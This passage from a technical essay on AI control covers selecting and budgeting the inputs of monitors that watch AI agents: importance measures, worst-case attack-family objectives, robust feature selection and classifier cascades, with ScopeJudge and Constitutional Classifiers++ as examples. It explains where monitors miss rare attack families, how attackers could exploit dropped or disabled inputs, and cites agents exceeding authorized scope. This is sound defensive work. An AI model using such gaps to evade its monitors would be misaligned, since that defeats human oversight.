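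To apply this idea to a monitor, the designer has to define failure narrowly. The full monitor in the example misses 55 attacks: 45 in family A, 9 in family B and 1 in family C. If failure means missing any attack, family A dominates the result again. If it means missing an attack in family C, the simplest equivalent is to calculate ordinary Shapley values with v(S) defined as recall on family C alone. With seven inputs, the designer can calculate these from the same 128 runs needed for exact Shapley values on overall recall. If the log adds 0.80 to family C's recall regardless of the order in which inputs are added, its Shapley value is 0.80, and the other inputs share the remaining 0.10 of the family's total recall of 0.90.

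The conditional version would be computed only on missed attacks, to measure which inputs change their suspicion scores most. That could help a designer repair a monitor, but it gives little evidence about which input is safe to cut.

### Estimating target Shapley effects from rare failures

Estimating these effects by simulation can take a very large number of runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for the simpler task of estimating the failure probability to within about 10%. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the estimate requires about 100,000 simulations, which produce around 100 failures. *Shapley Effect Estimation in Reliability-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis with Correlated Inputs* (Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio, 2022) reduces the number of runs needed with importance sampling, which simulates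 more cases near failure and then reweights them to correct for the excess. The method can reuse the simulations from the original estimate of the failure probability, but it relies on finding cases with similar input values, which becomes harder as the number of inputs grows.

Monteiro and colleagues aim to handle more than ten inputs. Their method needs only a sample of failures, the failure probability and the known distribution of the inputs:

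v(S) = p / (1 − p) × (average, over failures, of how much more common the values of the inputs in S are among failures than overall − 1)

In the river example, a dam release occurs on every flood day but on only 1% of all days, so it is 100 times as common on flood days as on days overall. The formula gives it a score of 0.01/0.99 × (100 − 1) = 1. High and low water from ordinary weather are each as common on flood days as on other days, so the ratio is 1 and the weather's score is 0.

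The researchers tested the method on a simple simulated system with 30 correlated inputs and a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. Their estimates of v(S) for three large groups of inputs roughly stabilized after 5,000 to 6,000 failures. Results were worse for a model of how forest fires spread, with 10 inputs and a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. The researchers used 5,400 failures and tried three ways of estimating how common each combination of input values was. The three sets of results agreed with one another but did not match the reference values. The researchers suggest that all three may have made similar mistakes because the inputs' distribution was too complex, or that they had sampled an unsuitable set of input orders. Agreement between the methods was therefore not good evidence of accuracy, and the method's error bounds do not account for this kind of bias.

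A designer with ten attacks in family C has far fewer than 5,000 failures, and nobody knows the true distribution of access logs. The definition of target analysis is therefore more useful for monitors than these estimation methods, at least when the monitor has few enough inputs to test every combination.

### Importance in the worst cases

Banks and investors use two measures of rare, large losses. Value at risk is a quantile. At the 99% level, it is the loss that only the worst 1% of cases exceed. Expected shortfall, also known as conditional value at risk, is the average loss within that worst 1%. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* defines it for a level α as:

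ES(α) = 1 / (1 − α) × the integral, from α to 1, of the loss at each quantile

According to *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026), expected shortfall has replaced the quantile as the official measure for setting minimum capital requirements. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) uses both measures for losses caused by AI.

For a monitor, the loss from a test attack can be zero if the monitor catches it and h_k if it doesn't. An input's tail importance is then:

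Tail importance(i) = ES(α) without input i − ES(α) with all inputs

The worst 1% of the 1,000 attacks is 10 attacks. With harms of 1, 1 and 100, the full monitor's worst ten are one miss with a harm of 100 and nine with a harm of 1, for an average of 10.9. Without the access log, they are nine misses with a harm of 100 and one with a harm of 1, for an average of 90.1. The log's score is the difference, 79.2. Removing the task description adds only misses with a harm of 1, so the worst ten still average 10.9 and the description's score is zero.

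*Expected Shortfall and Beyond* shows how to divide expected shortfall among the parts of a portfolio by averaging each part's loss over the worst cases. If we divide expected shortfall among attack families in the same way, family C accounts for 90 of the 90.1 units after the log is removed.

This loss doesn't affect the quantile. With or without the log, 99% of attacks cause a loss of 1 or less, so the 99th percentile stays at 1. If the red team had written 11 attacks in family C and the trimmed monitor had missed all of them, the quantile would have jumped to 100. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* describes value at risk as a sort of "best of worst cases scenario", because it doesn't depend on how bad the losses beyond it are.

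Statisticians have a separate measure of importance for models that predict a quantile. Nakamura and Shiraishi (2025), in *Asymptotic Theory and Phase Transitions for Variable Importance in Quantile Regression Forests*, define it as the increase in pinball loss when the model can no longer use an input:

Quantile importance(i) = average pinball loss without input i − average pinball loss with all inputs

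Pinball loss penalizes underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 95th percentile, predicting one unit too low adds 0.95 to the loss and predicting one unit too high adds 0.05, so the best prediction is one that the true value exceeds only 5% of the time. A designer could use this loss to find which inputs help predict how bad an incident might get. But Nakamura and Shiraishi prove that, for forests of decision trees, the usual confidence intervals fail when each tree trains on a large sample, which practitioners tend to choose for accuracy. Raguet and Marrel also object that importance at a quantile is hard to estimate and harder to interpret than an input's influence on whether a failure happens.

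The choice of objective can change how variables rank in importance, even when the data stay the same. *Stochastic Optimization Forests* (2020) simulated investment returns in which one variable mainly affected the average and another mainly affected the extremes. An ordinary random forest ranked the first variable higher, while a forest built to reduce conditional value at risk ranked the second higher.

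Tail importance works only when misses differ in harm. If every miss counts as 1, the worst ten attacks are all misses with or without the log, so every input in the example scores zero. The fraction of attacks included also matters. All the misses fit within the worst 10% of attacks, so at that level tail importance equals the harm-weighted score divided by 100 and ranks the inputs the same way.

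### Precedents in advertising and medicine

*Machine Learning at Scale* (Izrailev and Stanley, 2014) describes a system at the advertising company Collective that ran about 1,000 models to predict how people would respond to different campaigns. To decide which data to keep, the team removed a group of related features, such as everything about location, and rebuilt the models. They looked at the distribution of changes in AUC across models as well as the average, because some features mattered a great deal to a few models and very little to most. The equivalent for a monitor is to look at how the changes are distributed across attack families.

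The full test took too many resources to run continuously, so the team ran it occasionally on a representative sample of models. A sample can still miss the rare models that need a particular feature. If a feature matters to 5 models out of 1,000, a random sample of 50 will contain none of them about 77% of the time. For daily use, the team set a group's coefficients to zero and measured how much the predictions changed. They found that this change correlated with the results of the full test. They present these methods as working practice, not as an experiment on whether they protected the unusual models.

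Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, tested a correction for SHAP. They trained a neural network on 21 measurements from intensive-care patients, 8.8% of whom died. SHAP takes replacement values for missing inputs from a set of background cases, and the designer averages the scores over a set of explanation cases. The researchers made each set half deaths and half survivals, ranked the measurements again, and built new models from only the top few.

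| Measurements kept | AUC, original SHAP data | AUC, balanced SHAP data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.747 |
| 4 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| 5 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
| 8 | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| 9 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| 12 | 0.821 | 0.821 |
| 20 | 0.830 | 0.830 |

Balancing gave slightly better short lists and made almost no difference to long ones, which contain nearly all the measurements anyway. Lists of three and four measurements gained 0.014 in AUC, which is about as large as the margin of error on the full model's AUC. Balancing the background data produced that whole gain. Balancing the explanation data as well didn't add to it, but cut the computing time from about 17 minutes to 4. The study covers only one dataset and one network.

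A designer who balanced attacks against harmless transcripts in this way would still have very few cases from family C. If half the sample were attacks, in the same mix as the test set, family C would make up 0.5% of the total. To give family C real influence, the designer would also have to balance the attack families, and because family C has only ten attacks, that would mean using the same few transcripts repeatedly.

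### The largest of many noisy scores

Worst-family importance is the largest of several estimates, and the largest is often inflated partly by luck. Suppose a red team tests 40 families with ten attacks each, and an input has no effect on any of them. With the same random variation as before (3% of attacks changing in each direction), the chance that a given family appears to lose at least two of its ten attacks is about 2.7%. The chance that at least one of the 40 does so, giving the useless input a worst-family importance of 0.2 or more, is about 67%.

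A designer who trusted those scores would cut nothing, because nearly every input would seem essential to some family. The access log's score is much more convincing, since random variation on this scale would almost never remove eight catches out of ten.

Repeating the runs and averaging the verdicts reduces this noise, but ten attacks may still not represent their family well. To address that, the designer can use half the attacks to find the worst-affected family for each input and the other half to measure the loss. This removes the exaggeration from picking the largest result, but it leaves only five attacks in family C to measure the loss with.

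The designer could also average the few worst-affected families, which applies expected shortfall to families. Averaging the worst 4 of 40 makes the score less sensitive to a chance fall in one family. However, it would also reduce the log's score from 0.80 to 0.20, because the log matters to only one family.

### Families that nobody has named

Family scores depend on how the red team sorts its attacks. If the team had put family C's ten attacks in family A, removing the log would lower recall in the combined family by 8/910, or 0.009, and removing the task description would lower it by 27/910, or 0.030. Both worst-family importance and equal weighting would then rank the task description first, even though the monitor and the attacks had not changed. Harm weighting would fail too if the ten attacks got family A's weight of 1. The list of unique catches would still contain the eight lost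 attacks, but someone would have to read it and notice what they had in common.

A designer can search for unnamed families automatically. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, developed a method that looks for subgroups in which a feature matters much more, or much less, than it does overall:

Disparity(i, g) = | average importance of feature i in subgroup g − average importance of feature i in the whole dataset |

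Checking every possible subgroup would take too long, so the method trains a series of classifiers to propose promising ones. In data on school students, the average SHAP value for absences was −0.15 overall but −2.1 in a subgroup of about 2% of students. The method defined this subgroup mainly by the parents' relationship status and whether the students lived in a town. The researchers searched for subgroups in one part of the data, measured the disparities in another, and still found large ones. In about half their comparisons, subgroups that combined several attributes had larger disparities than any subgroup based on a single attribute.

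For a monitor, the attributes could be the tools an agent called, the type of task and the accounts it used. The importance score could be the number of catches lost, because the method accepts any score that is a sum over individual cases. A search might then find that the access log matters most for attacks involving a second account, even if nobody had labelled family C. Chang and colleagues searched for subgroups containing at least 1% of the data, and family C only just reaches that share of the attacks. The search could not find this subgroup if the red team had written no such attacks.

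## Choosing which inputs to keep under a budget

Importance scores rank inputs individually, but each input's value depends on which others are kept. A designer therefore has to decide what makes one set of inputs better than another, and then compare whole sets.

### Three objectives

Let S be a set of inputs, c(S) its total cost and B the budget. R(S) is overall recall when the monitor reads only S, and Rₖ(S) is recall on attack family k, both at the same false-positive rate. The designer can then aim for any of three things:

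- Highest average recall: maximize R(S), subject to c(S) ≤ B
- Highest worst-family recall: maximize the smallest Rₖ(S) over all families k, subject to c(S) ≤ B
- Lowest cost with minimum levels: minimize c(S), subject to Rₖ(S) ≥ mₖ for every family k

In *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security*, Krause, McMahan and colleagues set out the first two objectives for sensors that detect viruses spreading through a network. The average suits outbreaks that start at random, while the minimum, which they call "far more relevant for computer security", suits an adversary who knows where the sensors are and picks the outbreak they handle worst. *Randomized Greedy Methods for Weak Submodular Sensor Selection with Robustness Considerations* (2024) uses the same worst-case objective under a budget. With the third objective, the designer states what protection each family needs and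 then finds the budget required to provide it.

Suppose the access log and the task description in the earlier example cost the same, and the budget covers only one of them.

| Monitor | Overall recall | Worst-family recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.945 | 0.90 |
| Without the access log | 0.937 | 0.10 |
| Without the task description | 0.918 | 0.90 |

A designer who maximizes average recall drops the log. One who maximizes worst-family recall, or who requires recall of at least 0.85 for every family, drops the description. If the minimum for family A were 0.93, neither trimmed monitor would meet it, and the budget would be too small.

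The worst-family figure can also hide missed attacks. It is 0.90 both for the full monitor and for the one without the description, even though only the description reveals 27 of the attacks in family A.

In practice, designers tend to use the first objective. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as monitors that approve or block each action of an agent doing authorized hacking. Penetration testers had labelled 4,897 of these actions, of which 7.7% went beyond what the client had allowed. The researchers recommend two configurations. GLM-5.2, given general rules, the user's request and the agent's earlier actions, catches 87% of violations for $3.22 per 1,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the rules and the request, catches 94% for $4.20, but 61% of its flags are false alarms.

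Both recommendations are based on recall across all violations combined. The tasks tempted agents to commit several kinds of violation, such as accessing a forbidden computer, taking a forbidden action or using forbidden data. A configuration could have high overall recall and still miss most violations of one kind.

### How much harm justifies keeping the log

If each attack family is as common as in the test set, the break-even harm ratio is 3.4, as found earlier (27 missed attacks in family A divided by 8 in family C).

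Real attacks may come in different proportions. The general formula is:

Break-even harm ratio = (0.03 × family A's share of attacks) / (0.80 × family C's share of attacks)

The values 0.03 and 0.80 are how much recall falls after each of the two cuts. The table assumes that family A remains ten times as common as family B.

| Family C's share of real attacks | Harm ratio above which the log is worth keeping |
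|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 |
| 3.3% | 1 |
| 1% | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 34 |
| 0.01% | 341 |

If family C makes up 0.1% of attacks and a miss might do 100 to 1,000 times the usual harm, the log is worth keeping throughout that range. If the share might be 0.01%, the decision depends on where in that range the harm falls.

Dropping the log can also change family C's share of attacks. While the monitor reads the log, it catches 90% of family C attacks, so attackers gain little by choosing them. Without the log, 90% get through, compared with 5% of family A attacks. If attackers can find out that the log was dropped, family C's earlier share is therefore a poor guide to its later one. Once family C makes up about one attack in 30, dropping the log is the worse choice even if every attack does the same harm.

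### Searching through the possible sets

With seven inputs, the designer can test all 128 sets and apply any of the three objectives to the results. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so the designer needs a way to search.

The simplest method is a greedy search, which starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds whichever one improves the objective most. Krause, McMahan and colleagues explain in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives* that a greedy search for the best average reaches at least 63% of the highest possible value if adding an input never hurts, and helps less the more inputs are already present.

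The same greedy search can fail badly when the goal is to maximize recall on the worst-detected attack family. To adapt the researchers' example to a monitor, suppose there are two attack families and a budget for two inputs. One log reveals every attack in the first family, another reveals every attack in the second, and two weak inputs each reveal a different 1% of both families. Adding either log first leaves worst-family recall at zero because the monitor still misses the other family entirely, while adding a weak input raises it to 0.01. The search therefore picks both weak inputs and ends at 0.02, although the two logs together would reach 1.

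Krause and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a tiny fraction of the best worst-case result within a fixed budget, unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The third objective is easier. The designer caps each family's recall at its minimum level, so that further gains there don't count, then repeatedly adds the input that most raises the average of the capped values. In the example, with the minimum set at 1, the first log raises this average by 0.5 and a weak input raises it by only 0.01, so the search finds both logs. The resulting set costs at most a logarithmic factor more than the cheapest set that meets every minimum. If inputs differ in cost, the search divides each input's gain by its cost.

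Their algorithm, Saturate, tries different minimum levels until it finds the highest one the budget allows. The researchers tested it on a model of a city's water network with 12,527 possible sensor locations and 3,424 contamination scenarios. When the goal was to shorten the worst detection time, the greedy search made no progress and a search by random swaps did poorly. The worst time stays at its maximum until the sensors detect every scenario, so almost no single change lowers it. Saturate did better because its capped average rises with each additional scenario the sensors detect.

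On rainfall data, choosing sensors to improve accuracy at the worst location still gave good average accuracy, while choosing them for average accuracy made predictions at the worst location much less accurate. Protecting the worst case may therefore reduce average performance only slightly, though it lowers overall recall by 1.9 points in the access-log example.

These guarantees may not hold for monitors. The task description and the access log may help only when the monitor has both, which would break the assumption of diminishing returns. Adding an input can also make a monitor worse, as it did for two of the models in *ScopeJudge*.

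| What the monitor reads | GLM-5.2 recall | GLM-5.2 cost per 1,000 actions | GPT-5.4-mini recall | GPT-5.4-mini cost per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rules | 0 | $0.79 | 0.249 | $0.69 |
| Rules and user's request | 0.788 | $1.38 | 0.865 | $1.15 |
| Also earlier actions | 0.872 | $3.22 | 0.761 | $2.11 |
| Also summaries of tool results | 0.863 | $4.81 | 0.690 | $3.16 |
| Full transcript | 0.862 | $6.01 | 0.630 | $3.83 |

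The request is indispensable, because median recall across the eight models was 0.005 without it. Once the request was included, adding more text steadily lowered GPT-5.4-mini's recall from 0.865 to 0.630, although it flagged about a fifth of all actions each time. Caldwell and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences may be noise, but this drop is large. Designers who choose inputs greedily should therefore also try removing and swapping them, and compare the final set with the full monitor.

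### Distributionally Robust Feature Selection

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem in which one short list of measurements has to serve several groups of people. A health system might cut a long questionnaire to five questions, use them in every clinic, and let each clinic train its own model on the answers. Swaroop, Krishnamurti and Wilder (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Feature Selection*, choose the list that minimizes the error in the worst-served group:

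Minimize, over every set S of k features, the largest over all groups i of (the error of group i's best model using only S)

Testing every set of features would take too long, so instead of keeping or dropping each feature, the method adds an adjustable amount of random noise to it. A feature with no noise is fully available, and one with a lot of noise is effectively removed. Multiplying a feature by a number between 0 and 1 wouldn't have the same effect, because a model could divide by that number to recover the original.

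Retraining every group's model at each noise level would also be slow. Instead, the researchers train one model per group on all the features, once. If μᵢ(X) is that model's prediction for a case X, and X̃ is the same case with noise added, then for squared error the problem becomes:

Minimize, over the noise levels, the largest over all groups i of −E[(E[μᵢ(X) | X̃])²], plus a penalty for adding too little noise

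The inner expectation is the best guess at the full model's prediction, given only the noisy features. When noise hides something useful, these guesses move towards the group's average and their mean square falls. The method estimates each guess by averaging the full model's predictions over real cases, with more weight on those closest to the noisy one. It then adjusts the noise step by step to help whichever group is worst off, and keeps the k features that end with the least noise.

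Swaroop and colleagues first tested this on simulated data with 15 features and three groups. The first five features affected groups A and B in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancelled out when the data were pooled. Group C depended on four other features. The table gives the error of a small neural network trained on five selected features. An error of about 1 means the network did no better than always predicting the group's average.

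| Method | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso on pooled data | 1.009 | 0.574 | 0.108 |
| Lasso with more weight on badly served groups | 0.507 | 0.289 | 0.276 |
| Distributionally Robust Feature Selection | 0.225 | 0.289 | 0.279 |

Lasso is a standard linear method that drops features by setting their coefficients to zero. On the pooled data, it worked well for group C but not at all for group A, even though A was the largest group. The new method reduced the worst error from 1.009 to 0.289, but group C's error rose from 0.108 to 0.279. With ten features instead of five, the reweighted Lasso did about as well as the new method.

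The advantage was much larger on census data from California, Florida and New York, where the task was predicting household income from 7 of 18 features. The new method's errors were between 0.016 and 0.040, compared with 0.226 to 0.318 for the next best method. To save computing time, the researchers had first cut the list of features to 18 by importance in the pooled data. This is the same mistake as ranking a monitor's inputs by average importance, because it could have removed a feature that mattered in only one state before the robust method started.

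The method did not always protect the worst group. When the simulation had 35 more irrelevant features, the method's worst error with five selected features was 0.581, compared with 0.416 for the reweighted Lasso. In another simulation with a budget of ten features, the method's error on one group was 0.127, while most of the other methods had errors of about 0.004.

### PopFS: between the average and the minimum

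Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization*, introduce PopFS, which lets the designer choose how strongly to favour the worst-served groups. It combines the groups' results in a power mean. Applied to attack families with weights wₖ that add up to 1, this is:

M(α) = (sum, over every family k, of wₖ × Rₖ(S)^α)^(1/α)

When the exponent α is 1, the result is the ordinary weighted average. It approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 0, and the minimum as α becomes increasingly negative. The two trimmed monitors' scores below use the test set's shares as weights.

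| Exponent α | Without the access log | Without the task description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.937 | 0.918 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.924 | 0.918 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.872 | 0.918 |
| Towards −∞ (minimum) | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The preference changes at about −0.23. At −1, if the log is dropped, a small gain in recall on family C counts about as much as the same gain on family A, although family A is 90 times as large. With equal weights, as in the PopFS experiments, even the ordinary average would favour keeping the log.

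PopFS searches actual sets of features instead of adding noise. It trains a full model for each group and looks for features that help reproduce that model's predictions. It first ranks each feature by how closely it varies with those predictions, then screens the surviving features together. Starting from the top k features, it tries swapping one at a time for a feature outside the set. It ranks the possible swaps with a quick approximation and retrains every group's model for the most promising ones. It makes the best swap only if that improves the power mean on separate validation data, and stops when no swap does.

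The researchers warn that the first screen can discard a feature that is useful only in combination with others, and that no later swap can bring it back. They recommend keeping the early pool large. A similar screen on the monitor's inputs could discard both the access log and the task description when a harmful action is simply the opposite of what the task required. A monitor usually has few enough inputs to skip the screen.

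The comparison covered eight ways of splitting people into groups, across six prediction tasks, with six features and an exponent of 0. The score was the reduction in error compared with using no features. PopFS had the highest average and the highest worst-group score in every split, although some leads were too small to show at the reported precision. Its average was typically about 5% above the best competing method's, and at most 22% above.

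In one experiment, the task was to estimate COVID-19 hospital admissions in 43 US states from six signals, chosen from 2,110 measures of how often people searched for various symptoms. The features that ranked highest in the screens scored 0.573 on average but were almost useless in the worst state, where they scored 0.002. After the swaps, the average rose to 0.731 and the lowest state score to 0.333.

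In a separately tuned version of this study, moving the exponent from 1 to −1 left the average near 0.64 and raised the worst state's score from about 0.16 to 0.22. The selected signals became more spread out in time, perhaps because the earlier selection had included several signals with nearly the same information. When inputs overlap like this, a designer may be able to protect a badly served group with little loss in the average score. That isn't possible in the access-log example, because each input reveals attacks that the other doesn't.

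The new comparison also weakens the case for the earlier method, Distributionally Robust Feature Selection, which Wilder helped to develop. The method scored below ordinary Lasso on both the average and the worst group in all seven splits it completed, and it did not finish the COVID-19 task within 24 hours. On income data from ten states, its average score was 0.092, compared with 0.675 for Lasso. The original test used different states and features, but the reversal suggests that the method's large advantage in that test may not be reliable.

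With ten features, PopFS scored lower on the worst group than a simpler method in three of seven splits. In one of them, PopFS scored 0.004 and the best alternative scored 0.021. The smallest group in that split had only 294 people, so the difference may be chance, but a monitor's rarest attack families will often have far fewer cases.

### Keeping every input that might be needed

Hanada, Akahane and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift*, keep every feature that could become useful if the mix of cases changed within a stated limit, rather than choosing a single best set. They remove a feature only if they can prove that it would never be needed. The resulting safe superset may include unnecessary features but leaves out none that the best model would use.

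The proof applies to linear models trained with the Lasso's penalty. Each training case starts with a weight of 1, which can vary between 1 − δ and 1 + δ as long as the total weight stays the same. For each feature, the method calculates an upper limit on a quantity that determines whether the feature's coefficient could differ from zero under any of these weightings. If the limit is low enough, the feature can be removed. In tests on 16 datasets, the method could remove fewer features as the allowed change in weights grew.

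The guarantee is too narrow for the access log. Since δ must be less than 1, no case can count twice as much as before, so the method can't cover even a rise in family C's share from 1% to 2%. That rise would change the weights in the 1,000-attack test set by a total of 20, while the largest total in the researchers' tests was 1. The method also assumes that the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same, and reweighting can't add a family that is missing from the data.

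A designer can still list the attack mixes that seem plausible, find the best set of inputs for each, and keep every input that appears in any of those sets. This uses more of the budget than choosing one compromise set, but the designer doesn't need to know which mix will occur.

### From groups of people to attack families

Distributionally Robust Feature Selection and PopFS both allow a separate model for each group. That makes sense for a clinic, which knows which group its patients belong to, but nobody knows which attack family a transcript belongs to before the monitor reads it. A set of inputs could support a good detector for each family separately and still work badly in a single monitor that has to detect them all.

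A designer could run a separate monitor for each family, but the monitors' false alarms would add up. If 40 monitors each independently flagged 1% of harmless transcripts, together they would flag about 33%. To keep the total near 1%, each monitor could flag only about 0.025%, which would lower recall. When choosing a set of inputs, the designer should therefore measure each family's recall with the monitor they plan to deploy, at the false-positive rate it will use.

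Both methods also need someone to name the groups beforehand, and neither accounts for an attacker who adapts to the selection. Lyu and colleagues leave to future work new or changing groups and features that use different amounts of the budget. Krause and colleagues model an adversary, but it chooses from a list of known scenarios.

An attacker may also tamper with an input. For sensors that might fail, Krause and colleagues choose the set that does best after losing its most important members. Choosing inputs this way can reverse the earlier advice about duplicates. In the example with two command records and an access log, the best pair is one record plus the log, with a recall of 0.85. If an attacker disables that record, recall falls to 0.05. Keeping both command records gives a lower recall, 0.80, but recall stays the same if either one fails. This protection is lost if the attacker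 can disable both at once, for example because the same computer stores them.

### When one odd family takes the whole budget

Choosing inputs to help with the attack family the monitor detects worst can waste the budget on attacks that no input within the budget reveals. Suppose the monitor has room for one more input. The table compares a network log, which helps slightly with the very difficult family D, to a task description, which helps a lot with family A.

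| Input added | Family A recall | Family B recall | Family D recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network log | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Task description | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

A designer who maximizes worst-family recall keeps the network log, which gains two points of recall in family D and loses 32 in family A. Family D might be unimportant, or the red team might have labelled some harmless behaviour as an attack. The more families the designer lists, the more likely such a family will determine the choice.

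A less extreme power mean avoids this result. With equal weights and an exponent of −1, the set with the task description scores 0.417 and the set with the network log scores 0.410. The lead is small because family D's low recall still counts heavily. A designer who thinks this family matters less can reduce its weight.

Setting minimum recall levels for attack families makes the judgement easier to inspect. The designer could require 0.85 for families A and B and 0.20 for family D, then choose the set with the highest average recall among those that meet the minimums and fit the budget. Here the designer would keep the task description, because the other set falls below the minimum for family A. The low minimum for family D also records that the monitor misses four in five of those attacks, so someone can look for another safeguard.

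Those levels should reflect the harm an attack could do, not just what the current monitor achieves. If an attack from family D could cause a catastrophe, a minimum of 0.20 would be hard to justify, and neither set would be acceptable. The designer would then need a larger budget, a better source of evidence, or a way to use a resource-intensive input on only some transcripts.

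## Keeping an input without paying for it every time

A designer who can't afford to run the access log through the monitor for every transcript can still keep the log. The monitor can read it for only some transcripts or read a cheaper version, or the log can stay in storage until someone has a reason to look at it. These options differ in cost, in how long an attack goes unnoticed, and in how much recall they preserve on the family of attacks that the monitor needs the log to catch.

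### What a cascade costs

A cascade is a monitor in stages. A cheap first stage reads every transcript and escalates some of them to a costlier second stage, which can read more inputs. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage on one transcript, and e is the share of transcripts escalated, then:

Expected cost per transcript = c₁ + e × c₂

The larger of Ferrao and Kumar's monitors costs $0.18 per 1,000 transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.6 costs $95. A cascade that ran the cheaper monitor on every transcript and escalated 5% of them to Opus would cost about $4.93 per 1,000. Opus would account for $4.75 of that, so the share escalated affects the total far more than the price of the first monitor.

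Adding another stage can save money even when it settles few cases. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives an example with three stages that cost 1, 2 and 100. The first settles only 10% of cases, but if the middle stage would have sent those same cases to the last one, adding the first stage lowers the average cost per case from 2 + 0.20 × 100 = 22 to 1 + 0.90 × 2 + 0.10 × 100 = 12.8. Comparing the first stage with only the second would miss this saving, because the first costs 1 every time and avoids a cost of 2 one time in ten. The designer therefore has to compare the whole cascade with and without a stage, and check again after launch because the share of cases each stage settles can drift.

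### Why a second stage can't recover what the first one drops

Let qₖ be the share of attack family k that the first stage escalates, and r₂ₖ the second stage's recall on those attacks. Then:

Cascade recall on family k = qₖ × r₂ₖ, which is at most qₖ

Suppose the first stage lacks the access log and escalates 10% of family C. The cascade then catches only 10% of the family, even if the second stage reads the log and never makes a mistake, because the second stage never receives the other 90%.

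Lowering the first stage's threshold helps only if its inputs contain some trace of the attack. If family C looks like ordinary work when the log is left out, a first stage that escalates 10% of harmless transcripts will escalate about 10% of family C too. To escalate 90% of family C, it would have to escalate about 90% of all transcripts, which would cost roughly $86 per 1,000 transcripts in the example above.

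In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in a cascade that screens prompts sent to a language model. A keyword filter and a lightweight classifier based on word frequencies handle most prompts, and a neural network reads only those on which the classifier is unsure. Of 3,196 attacks from sources absent from the training data, the first two stages alone labelled 2,307 harmless, mostly with too much confidence for the prompts to reach the network. The network recovered 397 of these, so the cascade caught about 40% of the attacks, compared with 97.5% when the network read every prompt. Sending the network a wider band of uncertain prompts helped, but most of the missed attacks were still outside that band.

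*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) builds the stages into a single classifier of a model's internal activations. The classifier starts with a simple formula and adds more complex terms only while the result is uncertain. This performed about as well as using every term each time, with little more computation than the simple formula. But every term uses the same activations, so the later terms add no new evidence. And if the classifier is confidently wrong early on, it stops before later terms could correct the mistake.

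A second stage is better at removing false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if the two stages make independent errors, their recalls multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. With 95% recall at each stage and false-positive rates of 10% and 1%, the cascade has about 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. If the second stage repeats the first one's mistakes, the benefit disappears. The paper therefore recommends stages that differ substantially, for example in the model's provider or the kind of evidence they read.

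### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade that made it practical for Anthropic's classifiers to read more context. These classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the previous system, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's response without the prompt. The researchers replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which reads each response together with the conversation that led to it. Red-teamers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the classifier used 50% more compute.

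To reduce compute, the researchers put a classifier that uses about a third as much compute in front of an updated exchange classifier, and escalated about 10% of traffic to the second stage. By the formula, the two stages together use 1/3 + 0.10, or 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share the researchers report. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the original exchange classifier, although the updated classifier alone accounted for a factor of 3.

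The first stage accounted for most of the remaining compute, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe that reads activations the protected model has already computed. The probe adds almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula puts total compute at 0.055, about an eighth of the previous 0.43. The researchers report the same eightfold saving, which means the final system uses about 40 times less compute than the original exchange classifier.

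| System | Compute relative to the old system | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

An attack counts as a serious weakness if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Too few serious weaknesses were found to rank the last three systems, but there is no sign that the large saving in compute weakened the defence. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the share of traffic refused is close to the false-positive rate. The system that used the least compute refused slightly more than the two before it.

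For escalated exchanges, the final system keeps the probe's score and combines it with the classifier's, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, combining a probe with a text-reading classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone, while combining two text-reading classifiers helped only modestly. The probe and the text classifier agreed less about which exchanges were most suspicious than the two text classifiers did, so each could compensate for more of the other's errors. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same data they used to measure the gain, though equal weights did nearly as well.

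These results don't remove the limit on recall for a rare family of attacks. In the two-stage cascade, the researchers set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of their red-team examples. That target is an average over all the examples, so most of the ones the first stage missed could belong to one small family.

### How the Gemini probes did on different kinds of traffic

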